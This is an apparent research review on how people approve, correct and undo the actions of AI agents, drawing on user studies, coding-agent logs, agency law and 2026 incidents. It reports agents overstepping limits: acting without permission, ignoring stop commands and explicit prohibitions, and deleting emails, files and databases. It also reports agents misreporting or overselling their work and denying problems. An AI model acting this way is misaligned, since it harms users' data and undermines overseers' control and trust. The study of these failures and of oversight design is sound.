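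Participants worked under one of three designs. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed eight actions automatically and referred the other ten, including all those that overreached, to the 44 participants. In the third, 35 people first set rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. For each, they could choose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never".

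These are the shares of participants who approved each overreach action when the assistant asked:

| Overreach action | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
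| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who had written their own rules approved the most overreach. They chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 had run automatically.

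The 66.8% is not directly comparable with the other two figures, because people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts, and those who remained were probably more willing to say yes. But this cannot explain the whole gap. When every overreach action is counted, including those the rules blocked, 148 of 245 (60.4%) went ahead in this group, still well above 40.3% and 46.1%. After statistical adjustment, the group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from automated review was 14.5 points, but it was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

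Yan also added 19 of the 35 people in the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. The study can't show why people with their own rules approved more. They may have felt that choosing "ask me first" had already protected them, or taken each prompt as proof that the system was working. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

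Before the simulated day, participants answered general questions about what an assistant should do, such as whether it should read private messages they hadn't asked it to touch. In the rules group, 56 of the later prompts concerned an action for which the person had answered "never". Participants approved 24 of these (43%), and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one.

A person may object to an assistant buying extras in general but be happy to pay $12 for insurance on a particular trip, so approving the purchase doesn't prove that participants were careless. Approval at the prompt also authorises the purchase, which means the assistant has not acted without permission. Participants had nothing at stake either, because the study did not involve their own money or messages. The finding does suggest that people's general answers are a poor guide to their specific ones, and vice versa. An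 agent that finds a user's old "never" should not ignore it because the user once clicked "allow" on something similar.

On the study's final screen, participants saw a list of the actions the assistant had carried out and marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Yan reports no results from this review. The answers could show how many people who approved an overreach action regretted it a few minutes later, and what people thought of the 15 actions that ran without a prompt.

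### How much a click reveals

People who approve commands all day may pay less attention than Yan's participants did in an 11-minute session. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many people click without reading.

The 97% approval rate alone does not show that users are inattentive, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if the other 3% were unwanted. The contrast with plans is more informative but has other possible explanations. A plan describes the whole approach in ordinary language, and rejecting it may be the easiest way to ask for a change.

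Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

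Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the idea that repeated prompts wear people down. But the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain part of the fall unless Anthropic chose at random when the dangerous commands appeared.

Anthropic published these figures about its own product to support making the automated check the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code. But they refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and real users would have to refuse several times that share for their approval to be much of a safeguard. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that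 the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and users had chosen their own settings.

A simple calculation shows how much a "yes" reveals in each study. Approval is informative only if people say yes more often to actions they should want than to those they should not. The useful number is the ratio between the two:

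Ratio = share of wanted actions approved / share of unwanted actions approved

The people in Yan's study who decided on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the overreach, a ratio of 2.3. A ratio of 1 would mean approval gives no information about which kind of action was approved. Anthropic does not report how many ordinary commands its testers approved, but even if they approved all of them, the ratio would be only 1 / 0.864, or 1.16. After 50 prompts, it would be at most 1 / 0.95, or 1.05.

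Suppose that users should refuse 10% of an agent's requests. Among the requests that people approve, that share would fall to about 4.5% at the ratio from Yan's study, but only to 8.8% at the testers' ratio, and to 9.5% late in a session. An approval late in a session is therefore almost no evidence that the request should have been approved.

The two ratios measure somewhat different things. Some of Yan's participants may have wanted the insurance, whereas nobody should want a dangerous command. Yan's prompts also described actions in plain language ("Read your private messages"), which may be easier to judge than a shell command. Still, the comparison suggests that approval can be informative when people see a few clear requests but loses most of its value when they see many technical ones.

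Approval after the act probably shows even less than approval at a prompt, where a person can prevent the action with one click. Once the agent has acted, refusing means undoing what it did, and people tend to keep whatever is already in place.

### What informed approval requires

The law and the experiments suggest similar conditions for informed approval. The person has to know what the agent did and that it acted without permission. They also need any facts that could change their answer, such as the price, who received a message, or whether they can still undo the act. The approval has to be for that particular act. If an agent deletes a folder without telling the user, and the user thanks it for finishing the project, the user has not approved the deletion.

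According to the experiments, the person must also take in the information and have a reasonable chance to refuse. Showing the facts is not enough if they appear in the sixtieth prompt of the day. For the shirt, a good approval request might state that the agent bought it for $28 against the user's instruction and that the user can return it free within 30 days, then offer "keep" and "return" as equally easy choices. An "Order complete!" notice with an "OK" button gives the user no decision to make, even though clicking the button is technically a response.

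A record that someone opened a document is reasonable evidence that they knew what was in it, especially if they then acted as if bound by it, though they may still have missed a detail. A North Carolina jury instruction published by the UNC School of Government cites a case in which a court found that a party had ratified an agreement after receiving and reviewing the relevant material electronically.

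### Who answers for the act

When a person ratifies an act, they become responsible for it to the third party, as though they had authorised it beforehand. In the United States this can apply to wrongful acts as well as contracts, and an employer who ratifies an agent's wrongdoing may have to pay punitive damages. If the agent got the shirt for $28 by falsely claiming that the user was a student, and the user ratifies the purchase, the user may be responsible for the false claim.

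Ratifying can also affect the user's rights against the agent. Under the American rules, it normally releases the agent from the principal's claims, but not if the principal ratified only to avoid a loss. In DeMott's example, an agent lends out a principal's money without permission and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal can try to recover the money in the bankruptcy without giving up the claim against the agent. French and Belgian law go further and let principals ratify an act while expressly keeping their claims.

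These exceptions are useful for AI agents. A user may keep the shirt because returning it is a nuisance, or endorse an email because disowning it would embarrass them in front of a professor. In both cases the user accepts the consequences in their dealings with other people, but has not agreed that the agent was right to act. If courts treated the provider as the agent, the user should be able to keep the result and still complain to the provider. Otherwise providers would benefit from making unauthorised acts difficult to reverse.

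Under the Restatement, a principal who knows about an agent's acts and repeatedly fails to object may also give the agent actual authority for similar acts later. A user who keeps three unrequested shirts without comment could therefore find it harder to object to a fourth. Saying "I'll keep this one, but ask me next time" avoids the problem, because it approves one purchase and refuses permission for others.

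When a user clicks "allow" before the agent acts, there is nothing to ratify, and responsibility would normally pass to the user at once. This is hard to justify if the click was the sixtieth that day and the command was unreadable. The user formally agreed, but the developer decided how many prompts to show and what they contained, and has data on how rarely people refuse. A fair division of responsibility would depend on what the user could reasonably have understood from the prompt, and the developer would answer for dangers the user had no realistic chance of spotting.

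## Correcting the agent and negotiating over what it did

Someone who keeps a shirt that an agent bought, but tells the agent to ask next time, accepts the purchase and objects to how it was made. People can respond to an agent's edits in the same mixed way. For example, a user who wants to shorten a sign-up form might find that the agent has already removed four fields. They might object, ask why it made the change, have it restore the postal address but leave the other three fields out, or tell it to list any further deletions before making them. They might do several of these in one message.

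Keeping only part of an agent's work is easier with files than with contracts. A principal usually can't ratify part of a contract, because the other party needs protection, but a change to a web form involves no such party. The parts of a form can still depend on one another. If the agent also rewrote the code that saves the form, and only the address field is restored, the website may discard whatever people enter in it.

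### How often users push back

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public repositories, the shared stores that hold a project's code. The developers had installed a logging tool and agreed to publish their sessions. The researchers distinguish interruptions, which stop the agent in the middle of a turn, from three kinds of message that a user may send once the turn is over:

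| Form of pushback | What the user does | Example from the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Supplies missing information or changes the direction | The user points out that the agent overlooked an available data field |
| Rejection | Refuses or reverts the work | The user reverts work the agent had committed and asks for a completely different approach |
| Failure report | Reports that the result doesn't work | The agent reports a successful fix, and the user sends a screenshot of the feature still broken |
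| Interruption | Stops the agent while it is working | Asked to update a README file, the agent starts running installation commands; the user stops it and repeats the request word for word |

In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in one of three other ways in 45.7%, for a total of 50.2%. These figures come from the September 2026 version of the data. Other papers still cite 5% and 41%, which come from an earlier version with less than a third as many sessions. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

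The 45.7% includes turns in which users changed their minds ("actually, let's do X instead"), which may be no fault of the agent's, so it doesn't measure how often agents did something wrong. The definition of a correction is also too narrow in one respect, because it excludes users who ask for reasons before deciding whether to object. The researchers' instructions give "why did you use a list here?" as an example of a message that is *not* pushback.

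The labels are also uncertain. A small language model assigned them, and when tested on 100 messages that people had labelled, it correctly classified 79% as pushback or not. If it errs equally often on both kinds of message, the true rate is about 43%. If it errs on only one kind, the rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The data also exclude some of the worst sessions, because the tool publishes a log only if the developer commits some work.

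Users often stop an agent just as it is about to move from proposing to acting, before it has changed any code. Among the agents' last tool calls in interrupted turns, 14.7% were the call that ends planning and leads to execution, compared with only 0.1% of all tool calls. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that users reject far more plans than individual actions.

### What the disputes are about

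*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers object to, using 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from an early version of the SWE-chat data, and the other 14,789 were ones developers had exported to public repositories using another tool, SpecStory.

A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole, since a complaint in the eighth turn may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third. It recorded every breakdown that the developer had visibly objected to, with supporting quotations, producing 29,896 records. The same model then checked whether the quotations supported each record and kept 16,118 (53.9%), which the researchers call episodes.

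Two researchers read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. They also rated how completely the model had found the episodes in 30 sessions, with an average score of 1.77 out of 2. The model then labelled what had gone wrong in each episode, why, what damage it did and how the episode ended. The researchers agreed on labels for 100 episodes, and the model's labels matched theirs 84% of the time for what went wrong but only 64% of the time for how serious the damage was.

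An episode could have more than one label, so the shares below add up to more than 100%:

| What went wrong | Share of the 16,118 episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Told to make a minimal database change, it built a full migration workflow |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Asked to divide a list into pages, it built one that scrolls endlessly |
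| It misreported its own work | 22.58% | It declared a task fully complete, and the developer at once hit an error from a missing database column |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% | It added a test that expected the wrong year |
| It misdiagnosed the problem | 11.56% | It blamed outdated settings for errors in the project's own files |
| It overreached on its own initiative | 10.20% | Asked why a slide was in landscape format, it changed the format |
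| It issued a malformed command | 2.87% | It joined commands in a way the user's system did not accept |

Overreach is the closest row to acting before authorisation, though not an exact match. Tang and colleagues found that agents typically overreached by treating a question as permission to change code or by making wider changes than a narrow task called for. The developer with the slide turned out to want the whole presentation in landscape, so the agent had changed it in the wrong direction. The case also shows that asking an agent for its reasons, otherwise the mildest way to open a dispute, is risky because the agent may take the question as a complaint and act again.

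Broken constraints include some unauthorised acts, such as marking a task as done without the approval the developer had said it needed. But they also include cases where the agent kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told it not to, so adding the two categories together would not give a rate of unauthorised action.

Misreporting makes negotiation harder because developers can dispute only what they know about. In 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit constraint, for example by describing a requirement as met when it was not. Misreporting accounts for 22.58% of disputes, not of all the work agents do. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

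Most disputes did little lasting harm. In 90.50% of the 16,118 episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 1,372 episodes damaged code or other systems, and in 11 of those the damage was hard to reverse. In most of the 11, an agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation.

Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 user turns in command-line sessions and 13 in sessions inside a code editor, far fewer than the 46 pushback messages per 100 turns in SWE-chat, which covers mostly command-line agents. How often users object depends heavily on what counts as an objection, because a single episode can take several messages to sort out and Tang and colleagues leave out complaints without clear evidence of a breakdown.

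### How the disputes end

The logs show a resolution in only 1,504 of the 16,118 episodes (9.33%). The other 90.67% did not necessarily go unresolved, because developers are more likely to report that something is broken than to confirm that it now works. The visible resolutions came about as follows:

| Who resolved it | Share of the 1,504 resolved episodes | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, after the developer objected | 91.49% | 1,376 |
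| The developer, by taking over | 5.52% | 83 |
| The agent, without an explicit objection | 2.99% | 45 |

Tang and colleagues conclude from the 91.49% figure that safety depends on developers watching what agents do. That may well be true, but the figure is weak evidence for it, because an episode entered the study only if the developer pushed back. An agent that noticed and fixed its own mistake before anyone complained would usually not appear. The figure does show that when a dispute had a visible ending, the agent usually made the repair after the developer pointed out the problem.

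In a takeover, the developer reverts, repairs or finishes the work personally and mentions this in the conversation. Takeovers were most common after overreach, at 13.33%. Tang and colleagues do not state what this is a percentage of, but it must be the overreach episodes with a visible resolution, because 13.33% of all overreach episodes (about 1,644) would be 219, far more than the 83 takeovers in the whole study. If visible resolutions were as common after overreach as in the rest of the data, about 150 overreach episodes had one, and about 20 of those ended in a takeover.

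Tang and colleagues suggest that developers step in after overreach because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what the agent should remove. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. There were few cases, and the labelling model was also instructed to count developers as taking over if they supplied the correct code or answer in the conversation, so some of the 20 may have been ordinary corrections.

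### Acts that nobody disputes

The study included only episodes in which someone objected, so it can't show how often people let an unauthorised act stand. If the developer with the slide had been happy with the new format, or had disliked it and quietly changed it back in the editor, the study would not have recorded the episode, even though the agent would have overreached in the same way.

The discarded records suggest how many acts this may exclude. Of the 13,778 records that failed the second check, 14.97% (about 2,060) described an action the developer had not requested and had shown no sign of minding. That is more than the 1,644 episodes of overreach that remained. The comparison is rough because nobody checked whether all the discarded records described real overreach. The model was also told to leave such cases out from the start, so the true number of undisputed acts could be much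 higher.

Tang and colleagues point out that developers tend to complain about broken constraints and overreach but may fix a small coding error without mentioning it. The 38.33% and 10.20% figures may therefore partly reflect what developers find worth complaining about.

Engineers at Meta used a language model to classify about 42,800 runs of coding agents there and found unrequested changes in 6.62% of them (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Wink*). They counted these changes whether or not the user complained, which avoids the selection problem, but the study doesn't show what users did about them. To learn what share of unrequested changes people dispute, keep or quietly undo, researchers would need to connect each change with the user's next message and the later state of the file.

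### What the agent's reply does

Once a user objects, the agent's reply can settle the dispute or prolong it. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a developer pasted error messages that named certain files, and the agent replied that those files did not exist in the current project. The developer ran the program again and got the same errors. When the developer with the endlessly scrolling list asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that there was no need to. Both replies were in effect denials, and in each case the developer had to show that there was a problem before the agent would work on it.

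Most experiments on how a machine can regain trust after a mistake have used robots. Esterwood and Robert compared apologies, denials, promises and explanations when a robot violated people's trust several times. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), none of the four fully restored trust, although the robot's next mistake may have come before trust had time to recover.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews related experiments and finds that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at repairing trust as violations accumulate. A robot that breaks a promise also loses more trust than one that had tried a simpler repair. Denial is sometimes worse than not attempting a repair.

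Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a machine should accept the blame. Some of those in *WSM-Aware HRI* favour an apology in which the robot blames itself for the failure. But *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming external factors restored the most trust and admitting a problem of integrity restored the least. A machine's appearance may explain part of the conflict. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Kim and Song in which human-like agents regained more trust by accepting blame, while machine-like agents did better by pointing to external causes. Coding agents are hard to classify this way because they write like people but users know that they are programs.

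It is also unclear what kind of failure an unauthorised act is. If an agent asks "Shall I proceed?" and then proceeds without waiting for an answer, it may seem to have ignored a limit, and people could see that as a failure of integrity. If the agent attributes the act to how the surrounding program runs tool calls, it looks like a technical fault. That explanation may be correct and useful, but an agent could offer it as an excuse whether or not it was true.

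Ashktorab and colleagues tested apologies from chatbots based on language models. They showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot gave a booking time in the wrong time zone, invented a reference or gave career advice based on a gender stereotype. For each mistake, people compared apologies two at a time and chose the one they preferred. One kind just said sorry, another explained the cause, and a third expressed sympathy for the inconvenience or harm. People generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured sympathy after the stereotyped advice and had no clear preference after the invented reference.

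Every version of the experiment included an apology and the same successful correction, so the results show which apology people like best, but not whether apologising restores trust. None of the mistakes was an unauthorised act. Someone whose agent has emailed a professor without asking may care less about the wording of the apology than about whether the agent will act without permission again.

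An apology helps to answer that question only if agents that will stop are more likely to apologise than agents that won't. Language models apologise readily, so their apologies may carry little information. *From Apology to Action* (2026) proposes testing this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Two copies of the same model play each other, and the researchers check whether those that apologise then cooperate. No people take part, so the experiment tests whether the apologies are reliable, not whether users believe them.

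Coding logs give some reason to doubt that one objection is usually enough to stop a problem from recurring. When a session contained at least one of Tang and colleagues' episodes, the chance that the next session in the same repository also contained one was 51.9%, compared with 33.6% otherwise. This doesn't prove that agents failed to learn from being corrected, since some projects are harder than others and some developers complain more.

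A developer can instead set terms that are easy to check. In one of the 11 cases with lasting damage, an agent destroyed user data by changing a login service's settings, then attempted another change that would have deleted the accounts again. It wrote that it needed to stop touching those settings entirely. The developer told it to stop implementing and only plan a safe recovery. Any further edit would clearly violate that instruction, whereas people could disagree about whether an agent had kept a promise to "be more careful". The developer still has to notice any such edit, unless the surrounding program blocks it.

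Users' past objections could also help agents avoid later disputes. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 89 recorded sessions with simulated users, each based on what the real user had wanted and objected to. They told one agent to avoid the actions that the real user had objected to and another to repeat them. The agent that avoided them did better on 52 tasks, did worse on 23 and tied on the rest. Agents scored higher when they met the user's goals with fewer messages from the user. The study's design partly guaranteed this result, because the simulated users were based on recordings that contained the same objections. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the simulation works than that real users would be more satisfied.

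The correction can also come from another program. In Nanda and colleagues' system, a second model monitors the agent and sends it instructions when it strays from the task. In a 15-day trial at Meta, this reduced how often engineers had to intervene. The engineers could not see the instructions, so they would have known that the agent had strayed only if they noticed the effects themselves.

### Stepping in while the agent is working

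In the cases so far, the user objected after the agent had finished its work. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents Pista, a Microsoft Excel agent that lets users object while it works. Pista pauses whenever it has changed data or formulas, or made a decision that affects later steps. The user then sees an explanation, the formula and the affected cells, and can ask a question or request a change to that step alone. If the change affects later steps, Pista redoes them on a separate branch and keeps the original version for comparison.

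Pista still carries out each step before the user has approved it. But the user has only one step to judge at a time, and Pista does not start the next step until they are ready.

The branches came from an earlier study in which eight people tried a simpler version. All eight found it useful to correct a single step, but five hesitated to do so because they couldn't predict what else would change. One complained that there was no way to "revert a step". So people who disapprove of a result may still leave it alone because they fear that objecting will make it worse.

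In the main study, 16 people did one spreadsheet task with Pista and another with an ordinary agent, which made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Twelve were graduate students and the others worked in financial analytics.

| Average | Pista | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed correctly | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Length of each prompt, in words | 12.9 | 27.6 |
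| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The differences in the last two rows were statistically significant. Participants also seem to have sent fewer prompts with Pista than with the ordinary agent. The average for the ordinary agent was 4.00, but the paper gives Pista's average as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another.

Correcting the agent was easier with Pista, as the shorter prompts show. With the ordinary agent, many participants were reluctant to ask for corrections because they worried that it would redo everything and break parts that already worked. One participant wrote a long prompt describing the whole price calculation again, but with Pista could write "apply the final price point formula for order 1 - 7".

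Participants understood the work better and felt more in control, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. But the spreadsheets were hardly more accurate. The gain in problems found was about one extra problem for every three sessions, which is weak evidence with only 16 people.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review afterwards is not enough. Their experiment didn't test whether better review would be enough, because the ordinary agent offered only a summary. A fairer comparison would have been with an agent that made all its changes at once, then showed each formula and let people correct it separately.

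Taking part may also make people less careful. One participant said they trusted Pista more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking its work, although people completed about the same share of the task with either agent. In a one-hour session with an unfamiliar tool, most people will probably read each step before clicking forward. The study can't show whether they would still do so after several weeks or would start clicking without reading, as people do with permission prompts.

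## Undoing what the agent did

Undoing an agent's whole action can change things the person didn't expect, just as correcting one step of it can. The person also has to stop the agent, find everything it changed, restore the earlier state or compensate for the change, check the result, and then redo the work the agent was supposed to do.

### The steps and how they fail

A message telling an agent to stop is only more text for the model, which may not receive it before the next action or may not follow it. Ending the program is more reliable, but the person needs access to the computer it runs on. Some agents also act too quickly for a person to stop them in time. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Claude deleted the developer Sebastien Guillemot's files while testing a clean-up script. He stopped the process,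 but too late. Stopping an agent can also create a new problem by leaving a task half done. If the agent was moving files between two folders, some will now be in each.

To find what changed, the person can start with the agent's summary, but agents sometimes misreport their work. A list of tool calls is better evidence, though it may show only the command that deleted thousands of files, without naming the files. Version control shows which files differ from the last saved version, but only in the folders it covers, and it doesn't track emails, purchases or changes to an online database.

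Restoring the earlier state requires either an intact copy or an action that reverses the first one. The agent has a record of what it did, but it can misjudge the repair as badly as the original act. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error. It is safer to let the agent propose a repair but not carry it out, as the developer with the damaged login service did.

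A repair can look complete when it isn't. The files may be back but empty, or the restored database may be months old. For the sign-up form, the user should look for the postal address field and also submit a test address to see whether the website saves it.

After people undo what the agent did, the original task still needs doing. An agent given the same instruction and permissions may overreach in the same way again, which may be one reason developers sometimes take over the work themselves.

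### Three forms of reversal

The simplest way to undo an agent's action is to restore a saved state, such as last night's backup. This works even if nobody knows exactly what the agent did, as long as the backup covers everything it changed. But it also removes whatever the person has done since the backup.

Undoing one action while keeping later ones avoids that loss but is harder to get right. Suppose a shop sells a lamp for $100. An agent adds $10 without asking, and the owner later takes 20% off, which brings the price to $88. Subtracting $10 gives $78, but the lamp would have cost $80 without the agent's change. If the owner had taken off a flat $20, subtracting $10 would have given the right price, because additions and subtractions can be done in any order. Text files have a similar problem. Git, the version-control program most developers use, can cancel an old change and keep the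 later ones, but if a later edit touched the same lines, a person usually has to decide what the result should be.

When an agent's action can't be undone, the person can only compensate for it. A refund comes close to a full reversal because one payment is as good as another, but a correcting email doesn't, because the recipient has still read the first message. Compensation can also be a nuisance. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, a software engineer gave OpenClaw access to his messages and it sent more than 500 unsolicited ones to random contacts, so apologising to every recipient could have meant sending another 500.

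### GoEX: judging actions after they happen

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal for building reversal into agents. It argues that people find it hard to judge code before it runs, and often much easier to judge what it has done. It calls judging the results afterwards "post-facto validation". For this to be safe enough, the person needs a way to undo the action or a limit on the damage it can do.

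GoEX is a program that carries out the actions a language model proposes. When the model wants to use an online service, GoEX looks for a matching reverse action in a table. If there is none, it asks the model to write one, then records whether the reversal worked. This is meant to limit the model to one mistake per kind of action, though that mistake can still affect someone. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions they know are reversible. The reversal must also match the details of the original action. For example, deleting messages reverses sending them only if the agent deletes the right number.

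GoEX offers two ways to undo database changes. It can have the model write a reverse operation and test it in an isolated environment on a small imitation of the database. Or it can hold the change open in a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes permanent only on request, until the user commits it or rolls it back. This guarantees that the change can be reversed until the user commits, but it slows the database down, and other users may have to wait. For files, GoEX similarly offers either a tested reverse action or saved versions in Git. Saving a version after every action can use a lot of computing resources, so Patil and colleagues suggest grouping actions and saving only at certain points.

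GoEX can't unsend an email, so it limits the possible damage by restricting access. A user might allow the agent to read emails but not send them. GoEX also gives the agent only the passwords and keys that the request seems to need, which it finds by searching the request for service names. This is crude, since a request that says "don't touch my Slack account" would also match Slack.

The reversal tests also have a weakness, because the same model writes the action, the reverse action and the test, so one misunderstanding can affect all three. Patil and colleagues describe a design and did not measure whether people make better decisions when they judge results afterwards. They acknowledge that whether to judge the result or the process depends on the task. Tasting a cake is better than checking the recipe, but for an audit report it may be better to check the process. Judging the result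 also works only if people check it carefully, but most of those who received a substituted cancellation letter sent it.

Current products provide parts of this design. Cursor's "reject" button reverts edits, and Pista keeps the original when it redoes later steps. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* notes that Anthropic lets Claude Code users allow or forbid individual tools and control which folders the agent can access. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reports that Railway, which hosts websites and databases, holds dashboard changes for review until the user deploys them. Railway's own agent also submits destructive operations for review. But each of these protections covers only the actions that pass through it. A "reject" button for file edits cannot restore a database that the agent deleted by contacting the hosting company directly.

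### How the cost of undoing grows

Patil and colleagues warn that when people learn of an error late, the system may already have built further work on top of it. A small example shows what this does to the cost of reversal. An agent working on a website merges the "first name" and "last name" fields into one without asking, and the change takes five minutes to reverse. Over the following days, the owner adds other work:

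| Latest event before the owner notices | Minutes to undo the merge and adapt what depends on it | Minutes to restore the old version and redo everything since |
|---|---|---|
| The agent merges the fields | 5 | 5 |
| The owner writes a welcome email that uses the merged name (20 minutes) | 25 | 25 |
| The owner redesigns the page header (45 minutes) | 25 | 70 |
| The owner builds a customer list for invoices from the merged names (40 minutes) | 65 | 110 |
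| The owner designs an invoice that uses the list (60 minutes) | 125 | 170 |

The table assumes that adapting a piece of work takes as long as making it did. If r is the time needed to reverse the act itself, the two costs are:

Undoing only the act: r + the time for all later work that depends on it

Restoring the old version: r + the time for all later work

The invoice also has to change, because it uses the customer list, which uses the merged field. The page header depends on neither, so it adds to the work only if the owner restores the whole website.

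Suppose that keeping the merged field would create an extra hour of work for the owner later. Undoing the merge is worthwhile if it takes less than an hour. An owner who can undo the merge separately should do so at any time before building the customer list. An owner who can only restore the old version should keep the merge once the header is finished, because restoring that version and redoing the header would take too long. Either owner might have refused the change if the agent had asked, so keeping it after a late discovery is poor evidence of approval.

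Undoing an action can also suddenly become much harder. If a service holds deleted data for 48 hours, recovery may take a minute on the second day and be impossible on the third. The details of customers who joined after the change exist only in the new version, so the owner has to save them before restoring the old one.

### What users do in advance

In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied how people try to avoid having to undo what an agent did. They analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 people about agents that operate websites and apps by clicking and typing.

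Some users ran agents in isolated environments, and one recommended confining an agent to a single folder so it couldn't affect other files. Others wanted agents to wait for confirmation before sensitive steps. One interviewee described limits on running time and on tokens, the units of text that models process and users often pay for. People also used a secondary device to restrict what an agent could access, or kept it away from sensitive business documents.

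Almost all of these measures work before the agent has finished, perhaps because the agents offered so little help afterwards. One interviewee said that agents could rarely correct their mistakes after failing. Another lost a long screen recording when an agent accidentally clicked "stop". Agents could also be hard to stop. An interviewee found it "considerably difficult" to end a task partway through, and a Reddit user described an agent that kept creating new communications every day despite commands to stop.

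Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit with words such as "mistake" and "fault", and some of the posts describe fears about agents rather than experiences with them. The study therefore can't show how common the problems or precautions are, or how well the precautions work. Isolating the agent should protect a user's files, but it helps less when the task requires the agent to buy something or write to someone. Asking users to confirm actions brings back the problem of people approving prompts without reading them.

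### Three deletions in 2026

Three incidents from 2026 show how much the results of trying to undo an agent's actions can vary. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw to sort her email when it began deleting messages. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) quotes her posts about it. An agent in Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 destroyed the production database that customers of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, were using. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, described the incident in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Claude Code deleted 48,218 working files belonging to a developer whom it addressed as Craig, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*.

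| | Yue's inbox | PocketOS's database | Craig's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user had authorised | Suggesting emails to delete or archive, but taking no action until told | A routine task in a test environment | Rebuilding a test copy without touching the working files |
| Type of failure | An unauthorised decision | An unauthorised decision, made worse by an execution error | An execution error |
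| How the user learned of it | Watched it happen | Unclear, but within minutes | The agent reported it |
| What the user tried | Stop commands from a phone, then stopping it at the computer | An old backup, rebuilding bookings by hand, appeals to the hosting company | Unclear |
| What the user recovered | Unclear | All the data, according to the hosting company | Unclear |
| Who vouches for the account | Yue, with screenshots | Crane and the hosting company | Craig alone, in a post since deleted |

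Yue's instruction included the words "don't action until I tell you to", so the deletions broke an explicit prohibition. TechBriefly puts the number of deletions at more than 200. She sent commands to stop from her phone, but the agent ignored them, and she had to run to the Mac mini it was working on. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports her explanation that the size of the inbox had triggered compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the program condenses the earlier part of a long conversation, and an instruction can get lost. If Yue is right, weeks of good results on a small test inbox were little evidence of how the agent would handle the real one, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. A block on deletion in the program around the model would not have depended on the model retaining her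 instruction.

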